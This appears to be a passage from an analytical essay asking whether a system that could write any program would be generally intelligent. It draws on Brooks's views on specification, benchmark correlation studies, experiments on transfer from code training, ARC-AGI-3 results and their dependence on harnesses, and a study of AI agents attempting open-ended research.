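times as fast. The tool therefore makes the job ten times as fast only if at least nine tenths of the work was accidental, which Brooks doubted. If half of it was, the job becomes only twice as fast.

Brooks counted both deciding what to build and designing it as essential parts of building software. People who think that writing the specification is most of the work sometimes cite his statement that the hardest part is deciding precisely what to build. But by his account, a program-writer that receives the sorting formula and comes up with merging has also solved part of the essential problem.

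Brooks also argued that customers usually don't know what they want or which questions they need to answer, and that nobody can completely specify a modern software product before trying some versions of it. He therefore recommended showing customers early versions and revising the requirements. Even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and he thought much of the real work is correcting the specification.

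Writing code faster need not speed up this work to the same degree. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time on a project and an AI system makes it three times as fast. If everything else takes as long as before, the project becomes

$$\frac{1}{0.6 + 0.4/3} \approx 1.36$$

times as fast. The other 60% would include testing and review as well as deciding what to build, so a small overall gain would not show that specification is the major part of the job.

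Customers can also reduce the work by wanting less, and a narrow tool can satisfy far more of them if they are willing to adapt to it. Brooks recalls that in the 1950s and 1960s, companies refused to buy ready-made payroll programs because their requirements were too specialized. By the 1980s companies commonly bought such programs, although the programs had hardly become more flexible. A company that had paid $2 million for a computer could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program, but one with a $50,000 computer could not, so it changed its procedures to suit the software.

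### Which requests a narrow tool could handle

The answer depends on what the specification leaves for the program-writer to do.

| Specification | What remains to be done | Could a narrow tool do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete formula with known methods, such as sorting | Choose a method and write the program | Yes |
| Old program with thorough tests, such as Bun | Translate it and find what the tests miss | Probably |
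| Short request within one trade, such as Norwegian payroll | Supply the rules of that trade | Yes, with the right data |
| Short requests from any trade | Find out what each customer needs | Probably not |
| Complete formula with no known method, such as fast factoring | Discover a method | Unknown |

Fast factoring is a problem for the view that a narrow tool could always suffice when the specification is complete. One can state the requirement in a line, and everybody would recognise success. The program-writer needs no knowledge of nurses or tax law, but it may need mathematical ideas that nobody has had, and exhaustive search would take impossibly long to find them. A narrow system might find such a method, as AlphaEvolve's search found a better way to multiply matrices, but AlphaEvolve used a broadly trained language model to suggest changes. Deutsch's request for an explanation of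 dark matter is harder still, since nobody can write the test as a formula.

The amended premise 2 covers short requests from any trade, so a system that satisfies it needs the broad understanding that the argument from knowledge describes. Defenders of narrow tools can avoid this by having the tools accept only complete specifications. Someone else must then notice what customers forgot to mention and revise the requirements after the first version disappoints them. If another AI system does that job, as one of Drexler's services would, we have to ask whether that system is generally intelligent.

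## What current code-writing systems show about generality

People who think that a program-writer must be generally intelligent expect skill at programming to come with skill at everything else. Defenders of narrow tools think a system could program well without being good at other tasks. Nobody can settle this by examining a program-writer, because no current system can write every program, even within the limits of the amended premise 2. But language models now write a great deal of code, and researchers have measured what else the same models can do. This evidence is indirect, since what is true of a system that writes many programs may not be true of one that could write them all.

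### Models that code well usually do other things well

*Benchmark correlations*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares how different benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The median correlation is 0.73. It is 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks of different kinds, such as a coding test and a maths test.

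Charles Spearman found a similar pattern in people in 1904. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he explained this by a general factor that affects all of them. Researchers now apply his method to AI, with benchmarks as the tests and models as the people taking them. They look for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models, called the first principal component. If there are $k$ benchmarks and every two of them have the same positive correlation $r$, this component's share of the total variance is

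$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}.$$

With 12 unrelated benchmarks, the share would be only one twelfth, or 8%. With 12 benchmarks that agreed perfectly, it would be 100%.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard, with scores on all 12 benchmarks for 96 model configurations (a model that can run at several levels of effort counts more than once). The average correlation was 0.79, for which the formula gives a share of about 81%. The actual share was 79.4%. Zhu also used factor analysis, which divides up only the variation that the benchmarks have in common. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of this common variation.

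Zhu tested whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything separate from general ability. One of the four in the study, Terminal-Bench, tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands. The four did not form a factor of their own under a rule Zhu had fixed in advance. When Zhu predicted each of their scores from the other 11 benchmarks, a simple average explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%, so a single number predicted the scores almost as well as three.

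Other studies give different shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component explained only about half the variance in a more varied collection of benchmarks, which includes tests of vision, computer use and playing the factory-building game Factorio.

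Some earlier studies found that models' abilities were less unified. Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) and found three factors, which they identified as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found a general component, but its third component mainly reflected programming. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that cover too few abilities.

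### Why the correlation is weak evidence

Newer models have usually had more computation and more training data on every subject, so their scores in programming and science would rise together even if learning to program did nothing for science. In the same way, children with bigger feet read better because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons.

We can calculate how much of a correlation a third quantity could account for. Let $c$ be a model's coding score, $s$ its science score and $z$ the amount of computation used to train it. The correlation between coding and science among models with the same $z$ is roughly

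$$r_{cs \cdot z} = \frac{r_{cs} - r_{cz}\, r_{sz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{cz}^2)(1 - r_{sz}^2)}}.$$

If coding and science have a correlation of 0.73, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with computation, then controlling for computation reduces the correlation between coding and science to $(0.73 - 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.25$.

The real effect seems to be smaller than in this example. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, removed the part of each score that a model's size predicts. According to Zhu, this lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Companies rarely publish the size of their newest models, so Zhu used the release date for those instead. The date explained about half of the variation in the first factor. Removing the date's influence from every benchmark lowered that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop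 runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no drop.

These adjustments can also remove too much. If models became more generally intelligent between 2024 and 2026, adjusting for release date would remove some of the difference we want to measure. Neither adjustment accounts for shared training data, because a model can still have better data on every subject than another of the same size and release date.

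Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want all of the abilities. The argument that programming ability amounts to general intelligence requires something like the deep world. In the contingent world, a system could in principle be fully developed for programming and still lack the other abilities.

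A second, smaller component in Epoch AI's data is slight evidence for the contingent world. Models score high on it if they are good at carrying out tasks as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. The high scorers were mostly Anthropic's Claude models from 2024 and 2025, so the post calls the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and without a similar investment in advanced maths, its models were not exceptional at it. But the component is only borderline significant, and every model in the data had at least some of both abilities.

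The correlation also depends on which models are tested, and nearly all of them are language models trained for a wide range of tasks. FlashFill and chess programs, which each do only one thing well, would weaken the correlation if anyone could run them on the same tests. Epoch AI acknowledges in its FAQ that a highly specialised model may score low on its general index while being very capable in its own field. A general factor among general-purpose models is therefore little evidence about whether a narrow program-writer is possible.

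The factor may also differ from generality in people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* places people and models on one scale, which is difficult because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its 75% figure partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, because many of them measure the same thing.

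### What training on code improves

Researchers can test whether learning to program *causes* improvement elsewhere by training a model further on code and comparing its other abilities before and after. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which such training improved reasoning unrelated to programming. The usual explanation is that code is logically consistent, builds large structures out of small ones and is less ambiguous than ordinary language.

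Later results are more complicated. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The base version had only its initial training, while the instruct version had also learned from examples how to follow instructions. They trained both on about 12,000 programming problems, giving a reward whenever a program passed its tests. The table gives both versions' percentage scores on five tests that did not involve writing code.

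| Test | Base, before | Base, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 56.4 | 50.8 | 69.0 | 72.0 |
| Harder competition maths (AIME24) | 10.0 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| Combining numbers to reach a target | 1.1 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 |
| Working out who is lying | 17.9 | 13.9 | 10.1 | 17.6 |
| Logic grid puzzles | 0.3 | 31.2 | 31.5 | 32.1 |

The instruct version improved on four of the five tests, and the base version got worse on four. Some of these changes are tiny. On AIME24, which has 30 problems, each version's score changed by a single problem. Li and colleagues found that the base version had picked up rigid habits from the code, so the marking program often could not extract an answer from its output. Part of its decline was therefore in presentation, not reasoning. Part of its large gain on the logic puzzles may also have been in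 presentation, since the instruct version already scored 31.5% on them before any practice on code.

Li and colleagues also tested transfer in the other direction. After the base model practised combining numbers to reach a target, its average score on two coding tests fell from 67.5% to 29.6%. Improving one kind of reasoning can therefore damage another, at least in a small model with narrow training.

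In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a separate copy of a model on 3,000 examples from each of six domains: maths, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (working out what code does without running it). They then tested every copy on all six. Scores in maths, code and science improved even when the training came from another domain, but scores in logic, tables and simulation hardly improved unless the model had trained on that domain. Larger models, with 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

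Cheng and colleagues' results for simulation are surprising, because one would expect practice at writing programs to help a model predict what programs do. They suggest that the initial training had already given the model a lot of maths, code and science, and that reinforcement learning in any domain draws this knowledge out, though it cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. If so, improvement in maths after practice on code may come more from what the model had already read than from what programming teaches.

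How much a model's reasoning improves also depends on which code it trains on. Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Code Is Equal*, sorted programs by length and number of branching paths. In 83% of their experiments, training on one range of complexity improved reasoning more than training on a mixture. Some transfer comes from practice at following procedures rather than from code itself. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), reinforcement learning on algorithmic tasks, which need not involve writing a program, improved results in algebra by 29.1% and in geometry by 22.3%.

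Writing programs can also help a model without any further training, if the model can run them. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) reports that on a language task called Typos, ordinary models averaged 52.3%, models with extra training in reasoning 57.8%, and models that could write and run code 70.2%. Average scores also rose in the study's other areas, instruction following and formal reasoning. These models did other tasks better by writing programs for them, which is premise 3 on a small scale. But they had to understand each task well enough to see what program would help.

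These experiments suggest that learning to program can improve some other kinds of reasoning, mostly where the model already had some relevant knowledge, but can leave others unchanged or make them worse. The reinforcement-learning studies by Li and Cheng used models far smaller than the best current ones, and larger models might transfer more of what they learn.

### Puzzles as program synthesis

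Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to test the efficient learning that he calls intelligence. Each of the original tasks shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

We can treat such a task as program synthesis from examples, where the pairs are the specification and the rule is the program. For example, one pair might turn the row "red, blank, blank" into "blank, blank, red", which fits either "reverse the row" or "move everything two squares to the right". If a second pair turns "red, blue, blank" into "blank, blue, red", only reversing fits both pairs. A solver can also fill in the new grid without stating the rule, which Kant would call program induction.

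ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that players get no instructions and have to discover the goal for themselves. If the game is in state $s_t$ and the player takes action $a_t$, the next state is

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

for some unknown program $f$. Every move supplies one more example of what $f$ does. The player therefore has to collect the examples, find a program that fits them, and work out what counts as winning. In the terms of the previous section, nobody supplies a specification, and writing one is part of the test.

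The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level it is

$$\min\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right\},$$

where the human figure at the benchmark's launch came from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as that person gets 1%, not 10%. Later levels count for more. The formula punishes trial and error but ignores computing time, so a model may think for as long as it likes between moves.

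In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on ARC Prize's games, which people with no special training could solve (The Decoder reported 0.25%, before ARC Prize revised the figure). Yet it was also one of the best models available for programming. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, meaning that it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people that long. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so the model could often complete a job that would take a programmer more than a working day.

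Opus 4.6's low score on the ARC games refutes the claim that being good at the programming tasks developers usually test is enough for generality. It also looks like good evidence for the broader conclusion that programming skill does not bring general intelligence. But if ARC tasks are themselves program synthesis, the score shows that Opus 4.6 could not find certain fairly short programs that people can find. A defender of premise 4 can then say that it failed at the games because it was not yet a program-writer in the full sense.

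### The narrowing gap

The gap narrowed quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. That explanation would fit the deep world. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder also describes Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and statistically tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse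 than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though he can't tell from his results what data Anthropic used. The rise in scores shows that code-writing systems did not have to remain bad at unfamiliar games. It doesn't show that they improved because they got better at code, since the developers were improving everything else at the same time.

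Astra does combine the two skills when it plays. It recorded positions, rules and planned moves in an algebraic shorthand that it made up for each game. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote its own tools. For a maze with guards, it started with `maze_solver.py`, added `combat_solver.py` when it had to fight, wrote `patrol_solver.py` to model the guards' movements, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. This is the program-writer's method on a small scale, except that no customer explained the task. ARC Prize counts the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who took the test could not run code.

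### How much the harness adds

Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The provider's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses a long history instead of losing it. OpenAI designed these features for its models in general.

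The adapter made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar result for the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning.

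A low score may mean that a model can't work out the rules, or that it works them out but doesn't retain them. The standard score is the right one for comparing models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports put Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures come from different harnesses.

Harnesses differ in the kind of help they give. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a harness by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Those people had studied the first game and put some of the solution into the harness, much as Bob could hide his own explanation of dark matter in a program. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet makes the same distinction, ruling out harnesses that contain knowledge of the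 benchmark but accepting general settings that any customer can use.

By that standard, the adapter score fairly measures Astra with its memory. Premise 3 treats a program-writer, its computer and its stored programs as one system, so it would be odd to count the programs but not the memory. However, ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, by deciding for itself what to write down.

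With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. On this test it therefore learned from less experience than people did, which is the kind of efficiency that matters most to Chollet. But the count excludes what it learned in training, and the run cost about $17,000. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do.

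### Research without a clear test

Doing research is more open-ended than playing these games, because no scorer determines when a question is answered. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model can handle. The papers' answers were not online, so the agents could not look them up.

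The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to run the model, extra computers for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then marked the results as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 ("strong reject") to 6 ("strong accept"). They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the study, 9 of 11 colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors, but this did not happen.

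The failures were in judgement. Both agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own early ideas, but dropped them after small tests that could not have been conclusive. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after 5. The other found that a few signals did not work and concluded that no such signal would, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". Each agent left more than half of its money unspent.

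The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than rethinking the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that current systems may be better at judging research than at producing it. But both papers were bad, so these rejections don't show whether the reviewer would accept a good one.

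Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents outperformed human experts at AI research tasks with a fixed score, such as making a small language model train faster. People chose the measure in those projects, as they do for AlphaEvolve. But when agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question, the same kind of engineering skill was not enough.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all of the same failures, but Opus 5 and Astra are newer than the models in the study. The results show that a system can be better at engineering than at research judgement, but they don't show that this gap is inevitable. They also don't refute premise 4, because a system that could write any program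 could write one that prints a good paper, and these agents could not have done so.

### Whether current systems are already general

Some researchers, including Chen and his colleagues at the University of California San Diego, think the question is already settled. They hold language models only to the standard of an individual person, and most people could not write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days either, so the rejected papers would be only weak evidence against their view. A sceptic can answer that most people could learn over several years to do many things they can't do now, while a language model usually stays the same after its release.

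*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten equally weighted abilities, including general knowledge, maths, on-the-spot reasoning, vision and the storage of long-term memories. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 about 57%, with zero for storing long-term memories. Newer models would probably score higher. Programming is not one of the ten abilities, so a system could become a much better programmer without raising its score, unless that skill also improved its performance on the abilities tested.

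ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It calls Astra's results meaningful progress but is "not claiming that it is AGI", and it said when it launched the benchmark that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. At the end of October 2026, the news site EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. It said the ARC scores therefore leave open whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work.

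These verdicts differ mainly because they rest on different standards for similar systems. Chen requires the breadth of an individual person, Hendrycks and colleagues require a full set of human abilities, and ARC Prize requires the ability to learn any skill efficiently. A system that wrote nearly every program people asked for could still fail the Hendrycks standard if it couldn't remember customers after finishing their jobs.
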